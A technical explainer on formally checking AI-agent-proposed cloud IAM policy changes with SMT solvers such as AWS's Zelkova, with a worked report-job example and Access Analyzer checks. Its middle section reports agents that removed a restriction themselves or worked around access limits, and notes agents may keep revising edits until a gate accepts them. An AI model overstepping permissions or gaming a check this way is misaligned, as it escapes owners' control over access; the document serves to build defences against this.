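# Formally checking permission changes proposed by AI agents before they execute

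## Cloud permissions and the changes that agents make to them

Companies that rent computing from a cloud provider keep their files, databases and machines in an account, and written policies specify who may do what there. The provider's identity and access management (IAM) system stores and enforces these policies. People used to write nearly all of them by hand. AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools, now propose changes too, often as a side effect of another task. Before a change takes effect, a formal check translates the old and new policies into logic and uses a program to prove, across every possible request, whether the new policy allows anything that the old one (or a stated limit) did not. The check cannot determine whether anyone should have the access, because a policy does not record how sensitive a file is or what the person who requested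 the change intended.

### The parts of a policy

Take a job that builds a monthly sales report. It runs in an account at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, and reads its input from `acme-data`, a bucket, which is a named container for files in AWS's storage service S3. The policy that lets the job read the files for 2025 is short:

```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
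    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "s3:GetObject",
    "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::acme-data/reports/2025/*"
  }]
}
```

A policy is a set of statements, and this one has a single statement. The effect is either to allow or to deny. The action is the operation, here fetching a file. The resource is the set of files that the statement covers, identified by their full AWS names. The asterisk stands for any run of characters, including slashes, so the statement also covers files that don't exist yet. A statement can also have a condition and a principal, which this one lacks. A condition restricts a statement to certain circumstances. For example, a statement in the AWS user guide allows access to a bucket of confidential data only if the user has signed in with multi-factor authentication. The principal is whoever makes the request. The job's policy omits it because the team attaches the policy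 to the job's own identity, which is therefore the implied principal.

According to AWS (2025), IAM denies every request by default, except those from the root user (the account owner's login, which has full access). It allows a request if at least one policy statement allows it and none denies it, regardless of the statements' order.

IAM can refuse a request because a policy denies it or because no policy allows it, and adding an allow can reverse only the second kind of refusal. AWS's *The difference between explicit and implicit denies* gives the example of a policy that allows all IAM actions whose names begin with `Get` or `List` and denies all those that end in `Report`. IAM refuses `GetOrganizationsAccessReport`, which fits both patterns, because a deny overrides an allow. It also refuses `CreatePolicy`, which fits neither, because nothing allows it. If an administrator later attaches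 a second policy that allows both actions, `CreatePolicy` will work but IAM will still refuse `GetOrganizationsAccessReport`.

### Roles and kinds of policy

The report job runs under a role rather than using a password. AWS's *IAM roles* defines a role as an identity that has its own permissions and doesn't belong to any one person. A user, application or service assumes the role and receives temporary credentials for a session. Every role needs a trust policy, which lists who may assume it, and an identity-based policy, which sets what they can do after assuming it. Editing either policy changes access, for example by letting more parties assume the role or by giving more permissions to those who already can.

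AWS lists nine types of policy, and the most important distinction is between those that can grant access and those that can only limit it. Identity-based policies grant permissions to the users, groups and roles they are attached to. Resource-based policies are attached to a resource, such as a bucket, and grant access to the principals they name, who may belong to another account. Access control lists similarly give other accounts access to a resource, and resource shares give many accounts access to many resources at once.

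Some policies only cap permissions and grant none themselves. A permissions boundary sets the most that a user or role can get from its identity-based policies. A service control policy does the same for all the users and roles in an organisation's accounts, and a resource control policy does so for the resources in them. A session policy limits one temporary session, and an endpoint policy limits the traffic through one private network connection. A principal's effective permissions are what remains once all of these apply, but they can combine in unexpected ways. For example, a bucket policy that names a particular session can allow a request from that session even if the permissions boundary does not allow it. A single policy document is therefore weak evidence of what a role can do.

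### How agents come to propose changes

The most direct way for an agent to end up changing permissions is by repairing an access failure. A program fails with an "access denied" error, someone asks a coding assistant to make it run, and the obvious fix is to grant whatever was missing. AWS (2025) launched IAM Policy Autopilot, a free, open-source tool that analyses an application's code and drafts a baseline policy for it, on 30 November 2025. The tool plugs into assistants such as Kiro, Claude Code and Cursor through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to tools. According to AWS's security blog, the assistant passes the denial to the tool, which analyses it, proposes a fix and updates the permissions once the developer has approved the fix. The safeguard is the developer's review of the proposed change. This is good evidence that a large provider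 offers this kind of repair, but not of how many developers use it.

Infrastructure code is a second source of changes. Many teams use text files to describe what their cloud should contain, and a program such as Terraform compares the files with the cloud, prints a plan of the changes needed and then carries it out. These files also define roles and policies, so an agent that writes the code for a new service writes the service's permissions in the same edit. The identity that carries out the plan needs permissions too. IAM Policy Autopilot has been able to draft those permissions from the plan since August 2026, limited to operations on the resources in the plan, according to AWS's *IAM Policy Autopilot now supports Terraform plan files* (2026). The code and the plan show which operations a program needs, but not which files the owner of the data would be content for it to read.

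Drift occurs when an engineer changes the cloud by hand without updating the code. Terraform may undo the manual change on its next run. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) presents NSync, an agent that instead updates the code to match the cloud. It reads the provider's log of commands, infers what the engineer was trying to achieve and writes that into the Terraform code. In tests on 372 cases of drift in five real projects, NSync produced a correct update in 80 per cent of cases on a single attempt and 97 per cent when given three. An off-the-shelf Claude agent did so in 49 and 71 per cent of cases.

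Those cases concern infrastructure in general. Applied to permissions, the same method can preserve access that was meant to be temporary. Suppose an engineer widens a role's access to end an outage and forgets to narrow it again. An agent that reconciles the drift correctly will write the wider access into the code, where it looks deliberate. Yang and colleagues also point out that the agent cannot safely try an update on the live cloud, so it is limited to read-only tools such as syntax checks and previews. Comparing two policies works well within that limit because it requires only the policy documents.

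Until recently, agents often failed at this kind of work. In *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents*, Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4-era prototypes to make simple changes to existing virtual machines. The prototypes succeeded in between a third and two thirds of trials, depending on the interface. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Azure, AWS and Google's cloud all offer agentic services for operating and troubleshooting systems.

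Li and colleagues are mainly concerned with agents that interfere with each other, but two of their observations also apply to permissions. First, the provider receives each call in isolation, with no information about what the caller was trying to do. Second, error messages are poor guidance because the agent has to guess the cause. The cause is hard to guess when IAM refuses a request because no policy allows it. Whoever wrote the policy may not have thought of the request, or may have left it out on purpose, and IAM refuses it the same way in both cases.

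Some agents have guessed badly or have not treated the restriction as a reason to stop. At the RSAC 2026 security conference, George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, described one such agent at a Fortune 50 company. According to VentureBeat (2026), the agent lacked the permissions to fix a problem, so it removed the restriction itself, passing every identity check. SiliconANGLE's *AI agents are about to overtake cybersecurity* (2026) differs in some details. Both outlets relied on Kurtz and neither named the company, so the story is best treated as an anecdote.

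*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) provides firmer evidence, though about a different setting. Anthropic reports that its Claude models sometimes worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. It judged the real-world impact minimal, and none of its four categories of behaviour is an edit to a cloud policy.

Neither report indicates how common such behaviour is. Still, an agent that has permission to edit policies will pass any identity check, so a gate has to examine the edit itself. The gate is the step that receives a proposed change and applies it, refuses it or sends it to a person.

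### Three repairs for one job

In January 2026 the report job begins to look for files under `reports/2026/`, and IAM refuses it. No statement denies the request. The policy just stops at 2025. The team asks an agent to fix the job, and the agent could propose any of three edits:

- Candidate A adds `reports/2026/*` to what the role may read.
- Candidate B allows `reports/*`.
- Candidate C allows the whole bucket except `payroll/*`, by means of a broad allow and a deny.

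The job runs again under each of them, so a test that simply reruns the job cannot tell them apart. They differ in requests that the job does not make:

| File the role asks to read | Old policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `reports/2025/12/sales.csv` | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| `reports/2026/01/sales.csv` | refused | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| `reports/2019/layoffs.csv` | refused | refused | allowed | allowed |
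| `customers/emails.csv` | refused | refused | refused | allowed |
| `payroll-archive/2024.csv` | refused | refused | refused | allowed |
| `payroll/2026/01.csv` | refused | refused | refused | refused |

Requests that the job does not make today still matter because the permission to make them belongs to the role. A later version of the job can use that permission, and so can an attacker who gets code into the job or anyone else the trust policy allows to assume the role. Candidate C has an explicit exception for payroll, but it covers only one folder name and misses `payroll-archive/`. Candidate C also allows access to any folder added to the bucket later.

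The narrowest edit is not obviously the best one. Candidate A will fail in January 2027 for the same reason that the old policy failed, so a team that is tired of the yearly repair might sensibly choose B, provided that nothing in the older reports needs protecting. To choose, the team needs a reliable account of what access each edit adds. A ban on wider access would rule out all three candidates, because any repair has to allow at least one request that IAM refused before. The table can't provide the account either, because it has only six rows and there are far too many possible file names to try one by one.

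### Solvers, soundness and completeness

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is a program that decides whether a logical formula over strings, numbers and similar values can be true, and if so, usually returns values that make it true. The "theories" are its built-in rules for strings, arithmetic and so on. Given the formula for a name that starts with `reports/` but not with `reports/2025/` or `reports/2026/`, the solver returns an example, perhaps `reports/2019/a`. Given the formula for a name that starts with `reports/2026/` but not with `reports/`, it determines that no such name exists, without trying individual names. One part of the solver treats each elementary condition as a switch and searches for a setting of the switches that satisfies the formula. Another part, which contains the rules for strings, tests whether any string fits that setting. In the second example,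 the only setting that satisfies the formula has "starts with `reports/2026/`" on and "starts with `reports/`" off. No string fits it, so the solver discards it. When no settings remain, the solver has proved that no name satisfies the formula. For a policy change, the formula describes a request that the new policy allows and the old one refuses. Any solution is a concrete, readable request that serves as a counterexample to the claim that the change allows nothing new.

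A check is sound if it never reports that a property holds when the property fails in the model of the policy. Suppose the property is that the job's role can read nothing in the bucket outside `reports/`. A script that replays ten thousand requests from last month's logs against Candidate C and reports success if none of them could read another folder is unsound, because the logs may contain no attempt to read `customers/emails.csv`. A solver that has ruled out every possible violation does not have this weakness, unless it has a bug. But soundness applies only to the model, so if the translation into logic leaves out a bucket policy that also grants the role access, a sound check can pass while the customer file is still readable.

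A check is complete if it never reports a violation that the model does not contain. Soundness alone is easy to achieve. A check that rejected every policy containing an asterisk would never pass a policy that violates the property above, provided the rest of the policy named only files under `reports/`, but it would also reject Candidate A, whose asterisks are harmless. Such false alarms are a problem when agents propose the changes, because reviewers who see many of them may stop reading closely, and an agent whose edit is wrongly refused may try a worse one. On some formulas, solvers run out of time or return "unknown". A gate that treats "unknown" as a failure stays sound but raises some false alarms, while one that treats it as a pass is no longer sound.

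## Turning a policy into logic and comparing two versions

A gate that checks agents' proposals needs a program that can translate any policy into a formula for the solver. AWS built one called Zelkova, and *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) explains how it works. *CloudSec* (2023), which presents a similar framework that others can extend, notes that Zelkova is not open source. Most customers use Zelkova only indirectly, through AWS products such as IAM Access Analyzer. The 2018 paper is therefore the best guide to the translation, although AWS has since changed some of the solvers.

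### From statements to a formula

The formula has a variable for each part of a request: the principal, the action, the resource and every condition key that the policy mentions. A condition key is a named fact about the request, such as the network address it came from. A statement becomes four requirements joined by "and". The principal must be one of those in the statement, the action must be one of its actions, the resource must match one of its resource patterns, and every condition must hold. The report job's policy has one statement and no conditions, so its formula is short:

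```
principal = "report-job"
and action = "s3:GetObject"
and resource starts with "arn:aws:s3:::acme-data/reports/2025/"
```

The first line states the job's role, which is only implied in the policy document. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) does the same for a similar policy. The line is identical before and after the repair, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

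Zelkova then joins the statements into one formula for the whole policy:

```
(allow_1 or allow_2 or ...) and not (deny_1 or deny_2 or ...)
```

This formula is true for exactly the requests that the policy allows. It needs no separate rule to refuse requests by default, because a request that matches no allow statement makes the first bracket false. The order of the statements does not affect the result.

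Even a small formula can reveal access that a reader of the policy might miss. Backes and colleagues give the example of a university course whose policy lets everyone read all the files under `cs240/`, but denies students the file `Answer.pdf`. The formula is true, meaning that access is allowed, for students requesting the class roster. It is also true for a stranger requesting `Answer.pdf`, because the deny applies only to the principal `students`.

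### Wildcards, addresses and missing keys

Most of the work of translating a policy into logic is translating its string patterns. When a pattern has one or two asterisks, Zelkova breaks it into simple tests on the start, end and middle of the string. For example, `cs2*/*Exam` becomes "starts with `cs2`, contains `/` and ends with `Exam`". Zelkova also adds a clause to prevent the pieces from overlapping. Without it, `abc` would wrongly match `ab*bc` because it starts with `ab` and ends with `bc`, although the pattern requires two separate `b`s.

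This method fails for patterns with three asterisks because the tests do not check the order of the middle pieces. For example, `acbd` starts with `a`, contains `b` and `c`, and ends with `d`, but it does not match `a*b*c*d`. For such patterns, and for any pattern with a question mark (which stands for exactly one character), Zelkova instead writes a regular expression, a standard pattern notation that can express order and repetition. Regular expressions are harder for solvers to process than simple tests, so Zelkova uses them only when necessary.

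Letter case causes a similar problem because some condition operators ignore it and others do not. If every test on a key ignores case, Zelkova converts the values to lower case. If a policy mixes the two kinds of test on one key, that conversion would make the case-sensitive tests give wrong results, so Zelkova instead turns a case-insensitive value such as `Uploads` into a regular expression that accepts each letter in either case.

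Network addresses need a different theory. An IPv4 address is a number of 32 bits, and the range `11.22.33.0/24` contains every address whose first 24 bits match those of `11.22.33.0`. Zelkova represents the address as a bit vector, a fixed-length row of ones and zeros. It blanks out the last eight bits and compares the rest:

```
address_present and (address & 0xFFFFFF00) = 0x0B162100
```

Suppose an agent widens this range to `11.22.0.0/16`. The new formula checks only the first 16 bits, so the solver can find an address such as `11.22.34.1` that passes the new test and fails the old one.

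A request may not include every condition key, so Zelkova gives each key a variable for its value and a Boolean variable, such as `address_present`, for whether the request includes the key. An ordinary condition requires the key to be present and its value to match. If the operator's name ends in `IfExists`, the condition requires a match only when the key is present.

This difference matters when an agent repairs a policy. Suppose the report job's policy required requests to come from the company's private network, using the operator `StringEquals` on the key `aws:sourceVpc`, and the job failed because its requests lacked that key. An agent could fix the error by switching to `StringEqualsIfExists`. The edit adds eight letters and leaves the network's name in place, so the condition still looks like a restriction. But it now holds for every request that lacks the key, including requests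 from outside the private network. A solver finds such a request at once by setting the "present" variable to false.

### The comparison and its four answers

A new policy is no more permissive than the old one if "new" implies "old". An implication fails only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so Zelkova uses the solver to look for a request that satisfies "new and not old".

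Swapping the two policies gives a second formula, "old and not new", whose solutions are the requests that the change takes away. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) uses the same pair of formulas. Together they yield four possible answers:

| "New and not old" | "Old and not new" | The new policy is | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| no solution | no solution | equivalent | narrowing |
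| no solution | solution | less permissive | narrowing |
| solution | no solution | more permissive | expansion |
| solution | solution | incomparable | expansion |

A change is an expansion if it allows at least one request that was refused before, even if it also removes other permissions. Any other change is a narrowing, including one that has no effect.

Changes to the report job's policy can produce each of these results. Adding a deny on `payroll/*` to the original policy produces an equivalent policy, because the original never allowed access to payroll. Replacing `reports/2025/*` with `reports/2025/12/*` makes the policy less permissive, and adding a line for 2026 makes it more permissive. Overwriting 2025 with 2026 makes the two versions incomparable, because the job gains access to the 2026 files and loses access to the 2025 files. An agent could easily make this mistake by editing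 the existing line instead of adding one. A gate that stopped only "more permissive" changes would let the edit through, even though the edit grants new access.

In 2018, Zelkova returned only one of these four words for each comparison, and Backes and colleagues listed returning a concrete request as future work. The request is useful for a gate, as the three candidate repairs show.

### The candidates worked by hand

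All three candidates concern the same role and the same action, so only the file names matter. Write `in(x)` for "the file's name within the bucket starts with `x`". The policies are then:

```
Old:  in(reports/2025/)
A:    in(reports/2025/) or in(reports/2026/)
B:    in(reports/)
C:    in(whole bucket) and not in(payroll/)
```

For Candidate A, "new and not old" is true for a name that starts with `reports/2025/` or `reports/2026/` but not with `reports/2025/`. The name must therefore start with `reports/2026/`, and the file `reports/2026/01/sales.csv` is a solution. "Old and not new" would require a name that starts with `reports/2025/` but with neither of A's two prefixes, which is impossible. Candidate A is therefore more permissive than the old policy.

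For Candidate B, the name must start with `reports/` but not with `reports/2025/`. This year's files qualify, but so does `reports/2019/layoffs.csv`. The reverse formula again has no solution, because any name that starts with `reports/2025/` also starts with `reports/`.

Candidate C allows every name in the bucket except those that start with `payroll/`, which it explicitly denies. "New and not old" is therefore true for any name in the bucket that starts with neither `payroll/` nor `reports/2025/`. One solution is `payroll-archive/2024.csv`, which the deny doesn't match because it has a hyphen where the deny has a slash. The reverse, "old and not new", has no solution, because C allows every name that starts with `reports/2025/`.

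So the answer is "more permissive" in all three cases, and that alone doesn't help the team choose. A single counterexample may not help either, because the solver may return any solution. For Candidate C, it could return `reports/2026/01/sales.csv`, the file that the job needs, and a reviewer who saw only that request might well approve C.

Comparing the candidates with each other is more informative. "B and not A" has the solution `reports/2019/layoffs.csv`, while "A and not B" has none. "C and not B" has the solution `customers/emails.csv`, while "B and not C" has none. B therefore allows everything A allows and more, and C allows everything B allows and more. Each solution is a file that the wider edit exposes and the narrower one does not.

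A team might also want to know how much more access one edit allows than another. The tool Quacky estimates this by counting the requests, up to a chosen length, that a policy allows. Counting is much slower than finding one example. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control Policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024) reports that Quacky takes more than 100 seconds on average for simple policies that often have a single statement. The count would also give every file name equal weight, although one payroll file may matter more than a million old sales reports.

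### A hard problem that is usually easy

Backes and colleagues note that wildcards make Zelkova's problem PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class. Nobody knows a method that solves such problems quickly in every case, and most researchers believe none exists.

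A program can build a candidate name one character at a time, recording only which positions in each pattern the characters so far could have reached. This takes little memory because the program never has to store the name. But the search can take a long time, because each added pattern multiplies the number of possible combinations of these records, and in the worst case the program has to explore a large share of them.

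The problem is hard because a policy can check a whole computation recorded in a file name as a series of snapshots of a computer's memory. If each snapshot has six characters, the pattern `*1?????0*` matches any name in which a 1 in one snapshot becomes a 0 at the same place in the next. If that change is an illegal step, a policy could deny the pattern, along with every other pattern that marks an illegal step or a wrong starting point, and allow only names that contain a symbol for success. The policy would then allow some name only if the computation succeeds, so deciding whether it allows anything at all would be as hard as finding out how the computation ends.

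In most real access policies, the asterisk comes at the end of a pattern, and Zelkova turns it into a test of whether the string starts with the text before the asterisk. The policy language has no loops or arithmetic. As D'Antoni and colleagues describe the encoding, each elementary test concerns a single field of the request, so the solver rarely has to work out how, for example, a resource name and a network address constrain each other.

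Zelkova also runs several solvers in parallel and uses the first answer. In 2018 it used two general-purpose solvers, Z3 and CVC4, and Z3Automata, an extension of Z3 that AWS wrote for regular expressions. AWS needed the extension because Z3 and CVC4 sometimes failed on questions that look trivial. For example, neither could determine whether any string matches `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`. None does, because the first asterisk in the second pattern can match the extra `b`. Z3Automata converts each regular expression into a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads a string one character at a time and then accepts or rejects it.

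Backes and colleagues counted which solver finished first on two million randomly chosen checks. In the million that had no solution, Z3 finished first 965,092 times, CVC4 34,908 times and Z3Automata never. In their experience, a contradiction among the simple string tests was always enough to settle such a check. In the million that had a solution, Z3Automata finished first 525 times, often on problems that the other two could not finish. That share is tiny, but AWS was already running between a few million and tens of millions of checks a day.

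On a separate sample of one million policy questions, Zelkova answered 99 per cent within 160 milliseconds, including the time to read the policies and write the formula. Zelkova returns "unknown" when every solver runs out of time or the policy contains a construct it does not support.

By 2024 AWS had changed Zelkova's solvers to Z3, CVC4, its successor CVC5, and NFA2SAT, which reduces questions about strings to plain true-or-false logic. D'Antoni and colleagues tested them on 700,000 policies that contain network addresses, asking whether each was open to the public. They classed 71.5 per cent of the policies as trivial. NFA2SAT was fastest on 15.1 per cent and CVC5 on 13.2 per cent. Z3, which had been fastest by a wide margin in 2018, was fastest on only 241 policies. The average time was 8 milliseconds, and seven policies exceeded the three-second limit. These were all checks for public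 access, so the results are not evidence that Zelkova has become twenty times faster at comparing policies.

Clark Barrett, the Stanford professor whose group develops CVC5, says in Amazon Science's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers* that a change to a solver's code makes it better about 80 per cent of the time and worse the other 20. This is a likely reason for keeping an old solver beside its successor. The article reports that CVC5 handles about a billion solver calls a day. That total covers several AWS products, including some unrelated to access policies, and one question to Zelkova can trigger several calls.

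Using several solvers for speed makes the result less trustworthy, because a bug in any one of them can decide it. A wrong counterexample is easy to catch by evaluating the request against both policies, but a wrong "no solution" is much harder to catch, and a gate would let the change through because of it.

### A second implementation

Stedi, a company whose software stores and processes data for other businesses, wanted to prove that none of its employees could read customers' data. It built its own checker on Z3, closely following the encoding of Backes and colleagues. *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification* (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023) describes the checker. Stedi's work is evidence that a small team can reproduce the core of the method from the published description.

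The checker runs two tests on a role and a set of permissions. The first is the comparison above, which tests whether the role can do everything in the set. The second tests whether the role can do nothing in the set. If neither is true, the checker reports the case as inconclusive, and those cases led to the most improvements. In one check, Jeon and colleagues looked for roles that could both read and write files in any bucket. They expected no inconclusive results, but found a role that could read every file and write none.

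Jeon and colleagues wrote every wildcard as a regular expression, which is simpler but slower than Zelkova's mixture. On 1,000 randomly generated policies, the median check took 58 milliseconds and 90 per cent took less than 265 milliseconds. The slowest took 12.6 seconds, and the team had seen other cases take a minute or more. *CloudSec* also describes sharp slowdowns on policies with just one string field. A team that builds its own gate can expect a few checks to time out.

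Stedi's checker also leaves out conditions, which Jeon and colleagues planned to add later. Ignoring a condition on an allow statement makes a policy look more permissive than it is, so a check of who can read customer data can raise false alarms. The same check can miss real access if it ignores a condition on a deny statement, because the deny then looks broader than it is.

Ignoring conditions is worse when comparing two versions of a policy. If an agent fixes an access failure by deleting the requirement for multi-factor authentication, a checker that ignores conditions will treat the two versions as identical and report no change. A home-made gate that does not model conditions should return "unknown" for any policy that contains one.

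### Whether pattern matching would do

In *Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, a talk at the security conference fwd:cloudsec, Kaushik (2022) argued that Zelkova's formal guarantees are "likely unnecessary for the problem space". Kaushik was an undergraduate at the University of California, Los Angeles, and had helped to build a simplified version of Zelkova. Kaushik still encouraged companies to adopt such tools, and called checks before deployment their "killer use-case".

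The alternative to a solver is a set of rules that look for suspicious text, such as an asterisk where the principal should be. This approach has merit because AWS's own figures suggest that most policies are easy to check, and the three candidates for the report job don't need a solver. When each pattern has a single asterisk at the end, one pattern covers another exactly when the text before its asterisk is a prefix of the text before the other's. A few lines of code could therefore have found that A, B and C all add access.

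The trouble starts with conditions. Backes and colleagues compare two policies for a message queue. Both let anyone send messages, on condition that the source is a topic called `mytopic`. The first policy uses the operator `ArnEquals`. The second uses `ForAllValues:ArnEquals`, where the added prefix means that all the values of the key in the request must match. If the request does not contain the key, there are no values to fail the test, and the condition holds:

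```
First policy:   source_present and source = "mytopic"
Second policy:  if source_present, then source = "mytopic"
```

Anyone can therefore send messages to the second queue by leaving out the source. A rule that flags an open principal unless a condition limits the source would pass both policies. Zelkova reports that only the second is open to the world.

A pattern-matching checker can include a rule that flags `ForAllValues`, but the rule would also need to cover the `IfExists` operators, which have the same effect when a key is missing. It would raise a false alarm whenever another statement in the policy already denies requests that lack the key. Avoiding these false alarms requires working out how the statements combine, which means building part of a model of the policy language.

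Address ranges can cause false alarms in simpler checks. Suppose an agent simplifies a policy by replacing `11.22.32.0/24` and `11.22.33.0/24` with `11.22.32.0/23`, which contains exactly the same addresses. The solver finds the two versions equivalent, but a rule that compares ranges one at a time would report an expansion because the new range does not fit inside either of the old ones.

Kaushik's argument is therefore sound for typical policies but weak for a gate that must handle any policy. It is weaker still when agents write the edits. A person who occasionally changes a policy will seldom write an edit that a rule misjudges, but an agent that keeps revising its edit until the gate accepts it is far more likely to do so, even without intending to deceive anyone. Text rules can still save time on the forms for which they are exact, such as patterns with a single asterisk at the end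 and no conditions, provided that everything else goes to the solver.

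## The questions a check can put to a proposed change

A solver can compare any two policies, but someone has to choose what to compare a proposal with. For the report job, one reasonable comparison rejects all three candidate repairs, while another accepts two of them.

AWS provides these comparisons through the "custom policy checks" in IAM Access Analyzer. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* (2023) announced the first of them, and AWS (2024) added checks for public access and for access to critical resources. Each check takes policy documents as text, runs Zelkova on them and returns `PASS` or `FAIL`. When a check fails, it also identifies a statement that caused the failure, but only one at a time if there are several. It does not return a counterexample.

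According to AWS's *Checks for validating policies*, Access Analyzer occasionally cannot determine whether a statement grants the access in question, and it then fails the check. A `FAIL` therefore means only that the policy might allow the access, though a `PASS` is strong evidence that it doesn't. AWS charges for every check, so the cost grows each time an agent revises and resubmits a policy.

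### Does the change allow anything new?

AWS's *CheckNoNewAccess* takes an existing policy, a new policy and their type, which is either identity-based or resource-based (trust policies count as resource-based). It passes if the existing policy already allowed every request that the new one allows. In an example from AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*, the existing policy lets people start and stop a virtual machine only if its `Owner` tag matches their username. The new policy drops that condition, so the check fails.

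This check suits edits that should add no access, such as merging statements or removing unused permissions. It is the wrong test for a repair, because any policy edit that fixes an "access denied" error expands access. Candidates A, B and C therefore all fail when checked against the old policy.

AWS recommends fixing the statement the check identifies and rerunning the check until it passes. An agent that followed this advice would end up with a policy under which IAM still denies the report job access to its 2026 files.

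### Does it grant particular actions or resources?

AWS's *CheckAccessNotGranted* takes a single policy and a list of actions, resources or both. The check fails if the policy allows at least one listed action on at least one listed resource. If the list contains only actions, the check covers them on every resource, and if it contains only resources, the check covers every action on them. According to AWS's *Access*, a list can hold up to 100 actions and 100 resources, and a wildcard may appear only in the part of a resource's name that identifies the resource.

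Security teams can use this check to protect a few dangerous operations, such as switching off the account's audit log. It works less well for protecting data, because it covers only what someone remembered to list. Suppose the report team lists `payroll/*`. Candidate C passes because its deny rule covers exactly that folder, but C also lets the job read `payroll-archive/2024.csv`. If the team adds `customers/*` to the list, C fails and A and B still pass.

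The check also doesn't compare the new policy with the old one. If a role can already read customer files, every edit to its policy will fail the check until someone removes that access, even if the edit has nothing to do with customers.

### Does it stay within a reference policy?

The "existing" policy that `CheckNoNewAccess` takes as input need not ever have been in force. It can be a reference policy, which a team writes purely as a limit. The check then passes if the reference policy allows every request that the proposal allows. For the report job, the team could use this one:

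```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "s3:GetObject",
    "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::acme-data/reports/*"
  }]
}
```

Candidate A passes because `reports/2026/` lies inside `reports/`. Candidate B passes because it allows exactly what the reference allows. Candidate C fails because it also allows `customers/emails.csv`. With the reference policy, the gate can accept some repairs and refuse others, which it could not do with the old policy.

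The gate can then use the same check to choose between A and B. The check passes with B as the existing policy and A as the new one, and it fails with the two reversed, so A is strictly narrower and a gate could prefer it automatically. Not every pair can be ranked this way. If the agent also proposed allowing all of `reports/*` but only from the company's private network, a person would have to choose between that proposal and A. Neither is narrower than the other, because A covers fewer files but works from anywhere.

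AWS's sample reference policies for identity-based policies take the opposite approach. They allow everything and then deny the sensitive part, so a proposal fails only if it grants something on the deny list. One such policy can serve hundreds of roles, whereas the policy above fits a single job. But the check misses anything the deny list omits, so a reference that denied only `payroll/*` would let Candidate C through.

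AWS also warns of false alarms. Suppose a reference policy denies all S3 actions on one sensitive bucket. Some S3 actions, such as `s3:ListAllMyBuckets`, never apply to a particular bucket, but the checks do not model this. They treat listing all buckets as a possible action on the sensitive bucket, so a harmless policy that allows it will fail. The checks also have no information about which accounts belong to an organisation. If the reference policy allows access to a whole organisation and the proposed policy names one of its accounts, the check cannot establish that the account is part of the organisation.

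An old role's policy often already exceeds the reference, so a proposal that removes half of the excess still fails. A gate can avoid this by accepting a proposal that passes the comparison with either the reference or the old version, since a change that only removes permissions always passes the second.

### Does it still allow what must work?

A policy that allows nothing passes every check described so far. To rule out such "repairs", a team needs a lower limit as well as an upper one. The lower limit is a small policy that lists what must stay allowed, and the team checks that the proposal allows all of it.

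`CheckNoNewAccess` can test whether a proposal allows all the access a task requires if its inputs are swapped, although none of AWS's checks is designed for this. The list of required access goes in as the new policy and the proposal as the existing one. A `PASS` then means the proposal allows everything on the list. Because the check fails when it can't determine the answer, a pass is as reliable here as in the usual direction. For the report job, the list would contain `reports/2025/*` and `reports/2026/*`.

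| Check | No edit | A | B | C | Overwrite 2025 with 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new compared with the old policy | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| No access to `payroll/*` | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| No access to `customers/*` | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Within the reference policy `reports/*` | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Still allows the 2025 and 2026 reports | fail | pass | pass | pass | fail |

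Only A and B pass both of the last two checks. The lower limit rejects the change in which the agent overwrites 2025 with 2026. That change stays within the reference policy, and the job might even succeed when rerun if the January run reads no older files.

Eiers, Sankaran and Bultan combine the two kinds of limit in *Quantitative Policy Repair for Access Control on the Cloud* (2023). Their method starts with an overly broad policy, a set of requests that must stay allowed and a maximum number of requests the policy may allow. It tightens the policy step by step until the policy meets that maximum, while still allowing the required requests. An agent could use such a method to narrow Candidate C before submitting it, though the result would depend on how completely the required requests covered the job's needs.

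### Public access

Someone has to write each of these limits. AWS has written one that applies to every customer, which is that a policy should not grant public access. *CheckNoPublicAccess* tests a resource-based policy against this limit for any of 26 resource types and returns an error for any other type. It does not apply to the three candidates, which edit the job's identity-based policy, but it would apply if the agent tried to repair the job by editing the bucket's policy or the role's trust policy.

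The hard part is defining "public". It doesn't depend on how many people have access, as two examples in AWS's *Understanding S3 Block Public Access* show. A policy that opens a bucket to an organisation with what may be hundreds of thousands of users is not public. Another policy admits only a user named Alice, in the finance department, who has signed in with multi-factor authentication and connects from one particular private address. That policy is public, because any stranger can create a user named Alice in their own account, give her the right department tag and set up a private network with the right address.

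AWS therefore distinguishes between values that an outsider can choose, such as a username, and values that somebody controls, such as an account number or an organisation's identifier. The check collects the controlled values in a policy, treats their owners as trusted and tests whether anyone else has access. Bouchet, Cook and colleagues (2020) call the property being tested Trust Safety in *Block Public Access*. Their tool first removes the parts of the policy that admit only trusted parties. It can usually check the rest by inspecting the text, without calling a solver.

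This definition needs no input from the customer, but the check then infers trust from the policy it is checking. If an agent writes a bucket policy that gives account 111122223333 access to the payroll files, the check treats that account as trusted, even if the agent got the number wrong.

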